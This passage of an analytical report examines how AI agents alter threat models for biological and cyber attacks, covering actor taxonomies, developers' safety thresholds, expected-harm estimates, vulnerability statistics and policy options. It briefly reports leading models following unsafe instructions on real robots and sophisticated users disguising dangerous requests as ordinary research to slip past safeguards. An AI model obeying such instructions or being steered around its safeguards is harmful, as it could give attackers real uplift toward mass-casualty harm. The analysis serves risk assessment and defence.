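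Agents can already do some of this, but not reliably. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested agents based on seven leading models. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when they had to work out what a realistic project needed. They could operate the two tools in the case studies, though most made mistakes on some attempts. The leading closed models also refused many requests or had them blocked by filters, so the scores partly reflect safeguards rather than ability.

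Giving the agents more biological detail didn't reliably help them. *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, another RAND paper, argues that the way researchers design, run and score a test affects what its results imply about risk, and this finding is a good example. If the same agent succeeds with one set of instructions and fails with another, we can learn little from a single score about what a determined user could get from the agent.

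Better software skills mostly help with design and analysis. They may also reduce the number of physical experiments a project needs, if the predictions are good enough to rule out poor options. Somebody still has to make and test the remaining options.

### Purchasing

Buying materials and equipment involves a lot of paperwork, which agents handle well. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an actor who used Claude and other software to automate tasks such as comparing prices and keeping records, which would have taken a procurement clerk a long time. The actor claimed to be a procurement manager at an established organisation, so they probably already had an employer, a budget and customers.

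An agent can't make a seller accept an order or deliver it sooner. If a purchase takes 20 hours of paperwork and eight weeks to deliver, automating all the paperwork still leaves the buyer waiting eight weeks for delivery. Automation saves the most labour for an organisation that makes hundreds of purchases. A small group that needs a few difficult purchases saves some labour, but those purchases were probably difficult for other reasons.

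### Who can use help with biology

Anthropic's report also presents five cases in which working scientists, backed by institutions or research programmes, used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm, and the research could also have medical uses. It worries that such work is hard to tell apart from misuse. It says Claude's help ranged from organising documents to speeding up the research itself.

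These cases suggest that scientists who already have laboratories, materials and colleagues are well placed to benefit from an agent. A novice may learn more from the agent but can do less with that knowledge. If an agent doubled everyone's chance of completing a difficult project, a scientist whose chance was 20% would gain 20 percentage points, while a novice whose chance was 0.1% would gain 0.1 percentage points.

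However, these five cases can't show that novices get no benefit. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and it designed its biological filters mainly to keep novices away from the most dangerous information. If the filters work, few novices should appear among the serious cases, even if an unfiltered model would have helped them.

### Why physical controls matter more as knowledge gets cheaper

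Knowledge is easy to copy and very hard to take back, but sellers of materials and equipment can check their buyers. Governments and companies therefore control sensitive materials, certain orders, and the facilities that can do the work. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen both the order and the customer. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (May 2026) reported the first serious bipartisan legislation in the United States to make such screening mandatory.

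Controls like these become more valuable as other obstacles disappear. If a group has a 5% chance of acquiring the knowledge it needs and an independent 10% chance of acquiring the materials, its chance of getting both is 0.5%. A control that halves its chance of getting the materials lowers the overall chance by 0.25 percentage points. If agents raise the chance of acquiring the knowledge to 50%, the overall chance rises to 5%, and the same control lowers it by 2.5 points, ten times as much as before.

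Righetti and colleagues make this argument about biology. They expect coding agents to make digital safeguards easier to get around, so they want more effort put into physical checkpoints, including oversight of cloud laboratories, as one layer of defence among several.

Ouagrham-Gormley also supports material controls, although she thinks people exaggerate the danger from AI. In her view, export controls deny things to covert programmes and also push them into assembling equipment from different sources that doesn't fit together well. This second effect forces them to do more research and exposes gaps in their knowledge. Agents could weaken it, because making mismatched equipment work together partly involves writing software and designing small parts, and the agents in Toronto did both.

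Controls also burden honest customers, who far outnumber dangerous ones. If one order in 100,000 comes from someone who means harm, and a check wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 1,000 honest customers will face questions for every dangerous one. The checks might still be justified if they take a few minutes, but perhaps not if they delay medical research by months.

### Whether automation and outsourcing will weaken the controls

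The main objection to relying on physical controls is that the physical obstacles are shrinking. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* says that the need for laboratories, equipment and trained staff still hinders misuse, but less than it used to. The Frontier Model Forum expects agents to lower the barriers further as more laboratories become automated and open to outside customers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* puts agents that carry out laboratory work in its high-risk tier, on the grounds that their autonomy matters more than the sophistication of any single output.

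Outsourcing and automation affect the controls differently. A group that sends its work to a cloud laboratory needs less skill and no equipment of its own, but it has to show part of its project to a company that can refuse the job. Outsourcing may even make misuse harder if the company checks its customers and their experiments well, but one careless company could enable misuse by many customers.

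Ordinary safety measures won't do this checking. Turner distinguishes operational safety, which keeps an automated laboratory from having accidents, from biosecurity, which concerns what people use it for. A robot can stay within its speed limits while carrying out an experiment that nobody should do. A laboratory can't leave the decision to the model either. Bai and colleagues cite tests on real robots in which leading models followed unsafe instructions, and they argue that the limits have to be enforced outside the model.

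Automation that a group owns would be a bigger problem, because no outside company would see the work. For now, it takes expensive equipment and people who can maintain it. These laboratories still need a lot of attention, as the title of Sisson's Scientific American article, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026), suggests. But Bai and colleagues hope to open laboratory automation to researchers who aren't specialists in it, and there is no obvious reason they should fail. If private automated laboratories become cheap and easy to run, oversight of commercial facilities will catch less, and controlling the materials will matter more.

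## How threat models describe the attacker

Checks on customers may stop a student from ordering dangerous materials, but they won't stop a government that can make the materials itself. To judge whether a control is worth imposing, we have to say whom it should stop. A threat model describes the actor, the actor's resources, the steps that lead to harm, the safeguards that could interrupt those steps, and the harm itself.

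Changing one part of a threat model usually changes the others. If the likely thief of a hospital's patient records is a teenager with a free weekend, installing software updates promptly may be enough protection. If it is a gang that can spend six months on the job, the hospital also needs a way to detect intruders who have already got in. How much AI helps also depends on the attacker. A model that writes fluent emails in the hospital's language helps a foreign gang a lot but barely helps a local one.

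Analysts often sort actors into about five classes.

| Actor | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Time and public information | Training, and a way to tell good advice from bad |
| Lone expert | Skill in one field, sometimes an employer's equipment | Other specialties and extra hands |
| Small skilled team | A few specialties and some money | Enough workers and a secure place to work |
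| Large criminal organisation | Money, workers and suppliers | Rare specialists |
| State | All of these, and legal cover | Very little, though exposure may cost it more |

Agents mostly supply labour and explicit knowledge, so they do more to fill the gaps in the first three rows than in the last. But these labels leave out a lot, including how much time the attacker has, which for a "small skilled team" might be a weekend or five years.

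### A taxonomy with six attributes

Zhang replaces the single label with six separate ratings. The taxonomy is mainly for developers who publish their models' weights. They can't undo a release, so they have to think about attackers beforehand.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Types requests into an existing service | Does things with AI that the field thought impossible |
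| Knowledge of the subject | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One to four people who share all the work | An institution of 100 or more |
| Infrastructure | What anyone can get | Large permanent facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | Six months or more |

Infrastructure has four tiers and the other attributes have five each, so there are 12,500 possible profiles. Nobody could test a model against all of them, but testers who fill in the table at least have to write down which attacker they have in mind.

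Zhang's first example of an attacker is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone for several months, with access to a university laboratory but less than $1,000 and little experience of AI. The second is a gang of five with at least $50,000 and good AI skills, who know little about their targets and want to be paid within a week. Zhang would test a model differently for each, even though both could be called "moderately capable". Because the researcher already knows the subject, that test should measure help with planning and use participants with expertise. The test for the gang should measure how well the model fills the gaps in their knowledge.

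The profile also affects how many attempts a test should allow. If an agent succeeds at a task 2% of the time, it has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 5 independent tries and an 87% chance in 100. An attacker with enough time and money can make 100 tries. Zhang cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents did better at cyber tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so tests that allowed little of it may have underestimated what a well-funded attacker could do.

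The ratings are less precise in the top tiers, where complex systems belong. A group that can keep going for seven months gets the same rating for time as the IRA, which developed mortars for about two decades. The money tiers are based on forty European terrorist plots, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000, but few plots are as ambitious as Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas programme, which Zhang puts at $69 million in 2026 prices. Two people could also rate the same group differently. Zhang places the gang in a tier for groups that own their infrastructure, although the gang in the description rents it.

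### Whom the companies' thresholds concern

Many AI companies have published safety frameworks promising stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Zhang compared twelve of them in April 2026. Magic, which develops coding models, described the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Meta distinguished small cells with low or moderate skill from well-resourced groups of highly skilled people. Other frameworks, including Nvidia's, described no attacker. Major developers of models with published weights, such as DeepSeek, have mostly not said which attackers they are worried about.

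Two of the most detailed frameworks are the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still described in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What counts as enough help |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in obtaining and using a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
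| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team | Doing work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| OpenAI, "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | An expert, or nobody | Enabling the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole production cycle without human intervention |

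Anthropic defines a well-resourced team as a programme with millions of dollars and support from people who recently earned PhDs at leading universities. Such a team could be quite small. According to Anthropic (2026), the March 2025 version of its policy had a threshold for help to moderately resourced state programmes, and in May 2026 it revised its threshold for new weapons to fit the threat better. The current wording doesn't require state involvement.

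Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, which Zhang quotes, addresses threats from "low to medium resourced actors" in chemistry and biology, and from well-resourced states in cyberattacks. The choice of actor also affects how the company protects its models. DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from help with chemical or biological weapons probably couldn't steal a model's weights, though a capable criminal group might.

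OpenAI uses "novice" to mean anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which would include many biology graduates. A trial that recruited only people with no scientific education could therefore show little uplift even if a model had crossed OpenAI's threshold.

Neither company puts a number on "significant" or "meaningful" help, and how much a model appears to help depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with only the best models of 2023. Suppose a team would have a 10% chance of success with 2021 tools, 28% with the models already on sale, and 30% with a new one. The new model adds 20 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 2 over the models already on sale. Using an old baseline prevents a company from releasing ten models in a row that each add two points and calling each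 one harmless. Comparing with current models better shows what the company would achieve by withholding that one model.

A model can also fall between the two thresholds. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having crossed the threshold for known weapons but not the one for new weapons, yet thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model can evidently help a skilled team a great deal without replacing a rare specialist. Anthropic reached the same verdict on the thresholds for Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, points out that this verdict depended mostly on human testers finding weaknesses in the model's judgement, ideas and technical guidance.

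*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes filling the gap with warnings based on which bottlenecks a model reduces. The earlier example of a five-step project supports this, because fixing four of the steps raised the chance of success from 3% to 41%. A company that waited for the last step would act after much of the risk was already present.

### Novices or experts

People who want to concentrate on novices point out that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose a country has 100 million adults with no training in biology and 100,000 trained biologists, and one person in a million in either group would attempt a mass killing if it seemed possible. On average, that gives 100 novices and 0.1 biologists who would make the attempt. If AI raises a biologist's chance of success by 40 percentage points, raising a novice's chance by only 0.04 points would add as many expected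 successes.

This argument assumes that AI can raise a novice's chances at all. If one necessary step remains impossible for novices, a hundred of them are no more dangerous than one. The argument also treats attackers as individuals drawn at random, but groups look for people with the skills they need. Aum had a virologist, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

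Others argue that experts and small skilled teams will benefit first, because they can recognise bad advice and many already have a laboratory, materials and colleagues. If a company waits to act until novices succeed in a trial, skilled people may already have had the same help for a year or more. Their requests are also harder to filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and that models could speed up state weapons programmes. The company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which would be hard to justify if it were worried only about novices.

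In a chain of steps, filling one gap may help a skilled person who has only that gap more than it helps a novice who has five. Experts who could already do every step would need the least help, but hardly anyone can do them all. Aum's virologist, for example, was close to a novice with bacteria.

Laboratory trials so far have mostly tested novices, partly because experts differ so much that two small groups of them may not be comparable. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing each expert's performance with and without AI on two tasks of similar difficulty, with half of the experts using AI first.

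A trial that gave novices and experts the same agents and tasks, repeated with each new generation of models, would show how far novices lag behind experts. If novices catch up within a few months, testing experts first gives little warning of what novices will be able to do. A count of past attackers with relevant training would also help, as long as it included failed attempts, because counting only successes would make experts look more common among attackers than they are.

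The case for watching experts first is stronger, because an expert can get whatever a novice gets from a model and can also check it. Once an agent can do nearly all the work reliably, checking matters less, and the case for watching novices becomes stronger because they outnumber experts. Software is much closer to that point than biology.

### When the agent does the work

Threat models based on what a chatbot could tell someone made sense when people had to carry out the advice themselves. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations it describes. Such models would miss most of that activity.

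A test of knowledge could also rank models in the wrong order. In an earlier example, a model gave a novice the right advice 90% of the time, but the novice could rarely carry it out and succeeded only 9% of the time. Suppose a second model finds the right approach only 70% of the time, but then does the work itself and succeeds in 80% of those cases, or 56% overall. The test would rank the first model as more dangerous.

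OpenAI's thresholds partly allow for this. One part of its Critical threshold for biology requires no human expert, and its cybersecurity thresholds mostly concern what a model can do on its own. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The skill of the person using such a model matters much less than whether its safeguards hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published two weeks earlier, said the company would revise the framework to better reflect future models and the environments they work in.

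Zhang's taxonomy needs a similar change. It says that one person, however skilled, can't divide labour among specialists or run several lines of work in parallel. Sumner did both with 64 agents when he translated Bun. A threat model should therefore count people separately from working capacity, because money can now buy capacity without adding people who might reveal the project.

Tests of agents should also account for what the attacker can already do. Zhang suggests giving the model hints that stand in for the attacker's knowledge. Without these hints, an agent might fail at an early step that any expert could manage, and the testers would not learn that it could have done the rest.

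### Sophistication as a clue to identity

CyberScoop reports that for decades investigators treated a sophisticated cyberattack as a sign of a state and a crude one as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals. Anthropic says that sophistication is no longer a reliable guide to who is responsible. Check Point's researchers, for example, mistook VoidLink for the work of an advanced group.

Sophistication quickly becomes weaker evidence of a state attacker as agents help others carry out sophisticated attacks. Suppose, hypothetically, that states carry out 10% of attacks, and 80% of their attacks are sophisticated. If only 2% of everyone else's attacks are sophisticated, there is an 82% chance that a state is behind any given sophisticated attack. If agents raise that 2% to 40%, the chance falls to 18%, even though states behave as before. A crude attack remains good evidence that no state was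 involved, unless states start to deliberately make their attacks look crude.

Investigators still have other clues, such as the choice of targets, the language the attackers use and what they do with stolen data. Anthropic relied on targets and methods when it linked one espionage campaign to Russia. Methods may become less useful for identifying attackers, because anyone can now download free software that provides an arrangement of agents much like the one a suspected state group used in 2025. An AI provider's records could replace some of that evidence, but only if the attacker used a hosted model.

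Deterrence also weakens when a government is less sure who attacked it. A government that is 82% sure another state was responsible might impose sanctions, but if it is only 18% sure, sanctions would probably punish the wrong party. A guilty state could point out that a student with a few agents might have carried out the same attack. A government could also wrongly blame a rival state for a student's attack. Individuals are easier to punish than foreign intelligence services because police can arrest them, but police have to find them first.

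Sophistication is still a better clue about the attacker when the product is physical, because a complicated, well-made device suggests an organisation with a workshop or a person with access to one.

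## Does easier building lead to more or worse attacks?

A student with a few agents may now be able to do what once took a state. This makes the world more dangerous only if some such people want to do harm and would otherwise have failed. The argument that agents increase the danger has five premises:

1. Some people want to cause mass harm.
2. Lack of ability, more than lack of intent, has stopped them.
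3. Agents supply the ability they lacked.
4. The remaining barriers won't hold.
5. Defenders won't gain as much as attackers.

Each premise can be partly true, so we need to ask how much danger they add up to as well as whether they hold.

### Expected harm

A simple formula gives the harm we should expect in a year:

expected harm = willing actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

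Suppose 10 skilled people and 2,000 novices each attempt an attack once a year. If agents raise the skilled people's chance of success from 10% to 30%, two more attacks will succeed each year. Raising the novices' chance from 0.1% to 0.2% would also add two. A trial with about 120 participants would probably detect the first change, but detecting the second would take about 47,000. Researchers could therefore miss an effect on novices that adds just as many successful attacks, though it would matter less if the novices' attacks did less damage.

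Because the factors multiply, modest increases in each can also produce a large increase in expected harm. If agents raised all four by 50%, expected harm would be about five times as high.

The damage per successful attack is especially hard to estimate, because a few extreme events can dominate the average. Suppose 99 of every 100 successful attacks kill ten people each and the other kills 100,000. The average is about 1,000 deaths, but someone who studied 50 of these attacks would have a 61% chance of seeing no extreme one and therefore estimating the average at ten.

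Most of the expected deaths from biological terrorism may come from rare, extreme attacks. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. Yet Righetti estimates that epidemics started by one to five people already account for about 2,000 expected deaths a year, although no such attack has ever happened. The estimated size of these epidemics also depends on the extremes. Most of the methods Righetti compared give an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, which falls to between 0.4 and 1.1 million if we leave out epidemics that kill more than 100 million.

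### Are there people who would do it?

Aum Shinrikyo shows that some people want to cause mass harm. But almost all the experts Righetti interviewed thought that exceptionally few people want to start an epidemic. Most violent groups want attention or political change, and a contagious disease may kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person.

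That objection is weaker for doomsday cults and people acting alone, who have fewer supporters to protect. Even a very low rate of intent can also matter in a large population. Righetti's central guess is that 3 in every 100 million capable science and engineering graduates would try in a given year. If all 20 million graduates in the model were capable, that rate would mean about six attempts a decade.

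The guess could easily be wrong. In a survey that Righetti cites, estimates of this rate ran from 0.01 to 100 per million, though some respondents may have misread the question. Researchers can't run a trial to measure how many people would commit mass murder, as they can to measure laboratory skill.

### Ability or intent?

The usual explanation for why nobody has deliberately started an epidemic is that doing so is too difficult. Aum's biological programme supports this, since the cult had the intent and plenty of money but not enough skill.

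The best objection is that intent, rather than ability, may be what's missing, but the absence of attacks so far is only weak evidence for this. In Righetti's model, about 89,000 people could already engineer a known virus, and at the model's rates of intent they would make only about one attempt a century. We would therefore expect to have seen no attacks even if everyone willing and able had tried.

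The second premise is also stronger than necessary, since the argument requires only that some willing people lack the ability. When ability and intent are multiplied, doubling the number of capable people has the same effect whichever is scarcer.

Ability may also affect intent. Righetti points out that people are less likely to spend a year on something with a 1% chance of working than three months on something with a 20% chance. In the model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' success rate in the laboratory rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their rate of intent rises, to one in a million. If both rise to those levels, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

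### Why new abilities may go unused

Attackers often prefer simple, reliable methods. Righetti cites research finding that people acting alone usually choose simpler plots. Computer criminals show a similar preference. In a news report on Google's security research, Greig (2026) says attackers may find it easier to have AI study flaws that have already been fixed than to look for new ones. Many users are slow to install the fixes, so attackers can still exploit the old flaws.

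An invented example shows how this substitution affects the estimate. An attacker can use a simple method with a 50% chance of killing five people, or a complex one with a 1% chance of killing a hundred. If he wants to maximize expected deaths, he chooses the simple method, which gives 2.5 expected deaths rather than 1. If agents raise the complex method's chance of success to 2%, he still chooses the simple one, so the improvement makes no difference. At 3% he switches, but expected deaths rise only from 2.5 to 3, because he would otherwise have used the simple method.

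Real attackers don't calculate like this, and many would want much better odds before giving up a familiar method. But the example suggests that a long period without a particular kind of AI-assisted attack is weak evidence that it won't happen. Use of the complex method could rise suddenly once it becomes the easier choice.

Substitution also has exceptions. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the 11 September 2001 attacks because of its scale and complexity, but they went ahead. The few attackers who prefer an ambitious method may account for most of the expected harm if their method can kill far more people.

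### Do agents supply what attackers lacked?

Agents clearly supply labour and some skill for attacks on computer systems. In biology, Brent and McKelvey believe models can already guide motivated users. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April statement in which an international group of experts warned that better AI is reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse. Their warning is informed opinion rather than new evidence.

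The trials are the best evidence against this premise. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the early studies and found no statistically significant benefit in those that compared AI with the internet alone. The much larger Cambridge trial didn't show a clear benefit either. Ouagrham-Gormley adds, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, that most covert programmes start with little relevant expertise. Such groups might struggle to use good advice.

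These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and mostly measured advice to people rather than work that agents do themselves. Peppin and colleagues limited their conclusions to the models available at the time. The premise is well supported for software. For laboratory work it is plausible but unproven, and more likely to hold for people who already have some training.

### Will the remaining barriers hold?

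Some barriers are already getting lower. NTI's *Risky Business* says that cloud laboratories remove the need for years of hands-on training, and that fully automated research could arrive within a decade.

But governments can strengthen the barriers by requiring sellers to check their customers, and laboratories can do so by refusing suspicious work. An attacker also has to obtain materials and avoid the police, and agents help less with these tasks than with design. Whether the barriers hold depends on policy as well as technology, so we can't settle the fourth premise by studying AI alone.

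However, the danger can rise even if the barriers remain. The experts Righetti interviewed didn't think any single step blocks every attempt, and many compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese. If there are five independent barriers and each lets through 20% more people than before, about two and a half times as many people will get past all five.

### Who gains more in software

Software is the best place to test the fifth premise, because attackers and defenders have both used agents heavily in 2026. By mid-November, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 newly discovered security flaws in a public catalogue that year, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to the security company VulnCheck. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the 2026 flaws with AI's help.

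Attackers have exploited few of these flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites VulnCheck's estimate that the exploited share has stayed near 1.4%. If the total has doubled at that constant share, the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, from roughly 670 in 2025 to 1,400.

Other counts show smaller increases. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that recorded flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to a US government list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The totals differ widely because the lists have different standards of evidence, but all suggest that attackers are exploiting more flaws than before.

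AI may still have helped defenders more than attackers so far. In July, a VulnCheck researcher told Poireault that AI was helping more with finding flaws than with exploiting them (*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, 2026). Defenders who find a flaw first have a chance to repair it before anyone exploits it.

### Repairs take longer than discoveries

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners a powerful model for finding flaws in important software. Seven months later, only 217 of the flaws in the project's public ledger had been marked as fixed (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares those 217 fixes with 37,966 findings. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly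 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) also said in October that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate findings, and that this reviewing was the bottleneck. But 217 is less than 4% even of the 6,000 reviewed.

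Agents haven't removed the need for skilled people to check and repair flaws. VulnCheck notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious flaws, and the models seldom closed every route of attack without breaking something else. Stronger models have since come out, so repairs may have improved.

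Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. In one case, Google saw attackers use a flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups had joined them within a week. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install fixes. If attackers need 40 days to work out how to use a flaw, the company is protected in time, but if agents cut this to 4 days, it is exposed for 26 days.

This imbalance may not last. Cisco's researchers expect discoveries of flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. If new code contains fewer flaws, defenders could eventually be better off than before AI. For now, the fifth premise is most convincing for organisations that are slow to install patches, and much less convincing for those that can patch their software in hours.

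### Why biology may be different

A software company can write one fix and send it to a billion computers almost for free, but a new vaccine has to be tested and manufactured, and health workers have to give it to people one at a time. Companies can also restore lost data from a backup, whereas deaths are permanent.

Software defenders can search their own programs for flaws and fix them before an attack. People defending against biological attacks can prepare for known diseases, but they can't remove a weakness from the human body in the same way. An infection also spreads by itself, whereas many computer attacks affect only the organisations the attacker chose.

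Physical work slows both attackers and defenders in biology, so agents help them less there than in software. But an attacker may need to succeed only once, while defenders may have to protect millions of people.

Some biological defences don't depend on knowing what the attacker will do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, lists measures to reduce the spread of disease indoors, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and better surveillance. Defenders can prepare these before an attack, which makes slow production less of a problem. The evidence from software shows how useful preparation is, but we can't use it to determine whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage in biology.

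### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

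The institute later surveyed forecasters before and after they saw the results of the Cambridge trial. Parry and colleagues asked for the probability of an outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 people who answered both times, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nine raised their estimates, 26 lowered them and 30 left them unchanged. The definition included laboratory accidents, so these aren't forecasts of attacks alone.

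The forecasters also considered a hypothetical trial in which 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without. Their median risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in the completion rate little more than doubled the estimated risk. This result would follow if novices accounted for 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3% and only their share grew fivefold. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but they evidently thought much of the risk would come from other sources.

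Righetti considers a larger change, in which AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a known virus, and also helps them plan an attack. The number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly risk of an epidemic from a lone attacker or very small group rises less steeply, from 0.15% to about 1%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try. Eleven outside reviewers gave similar estimates, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%, but they had read Righetti's draft first, which may have influenced them.

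All these estimates are very uncertain. Before the trial, the middle half of the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The forecasts later converged, but this may partly reflect conformity, because the forecasters had seen one another's answers. Waiting won't settle the matter soon, because the chance of no such epidemic in ten years is 97% at a risk of 0.3% a year and still 86% at 1.5%.

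The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI raises biological and chemical risk, gives no single figure for the increase, and calls the evidence of real-world uplift mixed. It cites one study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon, and earlier studies that found little or no effect. It also says that existing tests could overstate or understate the danger. This is a fair summary, and it does not support treating either catastrophe or safety as established.

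### Which policies follow

People who doubt different premises tend to favour different policies, and each policy acts on a different part of the formula.

| Policy | What it mainly reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards and limits on access to AI models | Chance of success | Users can remove safeguards from models they run themselves |
| Controls on materials | Chance of success | One careless seller can undo much of the benefit |
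| Export controls and inspections | Attempts and chance of success | They reach states and large groups more easily than individuals |
| Faster software repairs | Chance of success | Skilled people still have to check the repairs |
| Better protection against disease | Damage per success | It is slow and expensive to build |

People who think agents supply the missing ability want safeguards on the models. Righetti favours targeted measures that preserve AI's benefits for science and medicine, and compares them to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. Brent and McKelvey say better tests may not be enough without broader measures. Safeguards are much patchier for specialised biological tools than for the leading general models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

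Limits on access can also hurt defenders, because software owners can use the same methods as attackers to find flaws. Giving vetted organisations more access than the public reduces this problem, but a small hospital or a volunteer programmer may have trouble getting approved.

Ouagrham-Gormley, who doubts that agents remove the main barriers, would rather disrupt how covert programmes acquire expertise and fit their stages together. She wants export controls, and on-site inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons. She argues that inspections could help even if they never catch anyone, because the Iraqi, Soviet and Aum Shinrikyo programmes reacted to the threat of detection by stopping work, moving equipment or destroying documents. She warns against regulating a new technology based on worst-case scenarios.

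Her approach is well suited to states and organised groups. It is less useful against one person with a computer, who has no programme to inspect, though fear of police attention could still delay someone who needs a laboratory.

Stronger defence appeals most to people who expect the other barriers to fail, but it is useful whichever premises are true. If AI-assisted novices account for a third of the risk of an epidemic, a perfect safeguard against them would remove only that third. Halving the deaths from every epidemic would remove half of the risk, including risk from state attacks and laboratory accidents. It would also save people from natural diseases.
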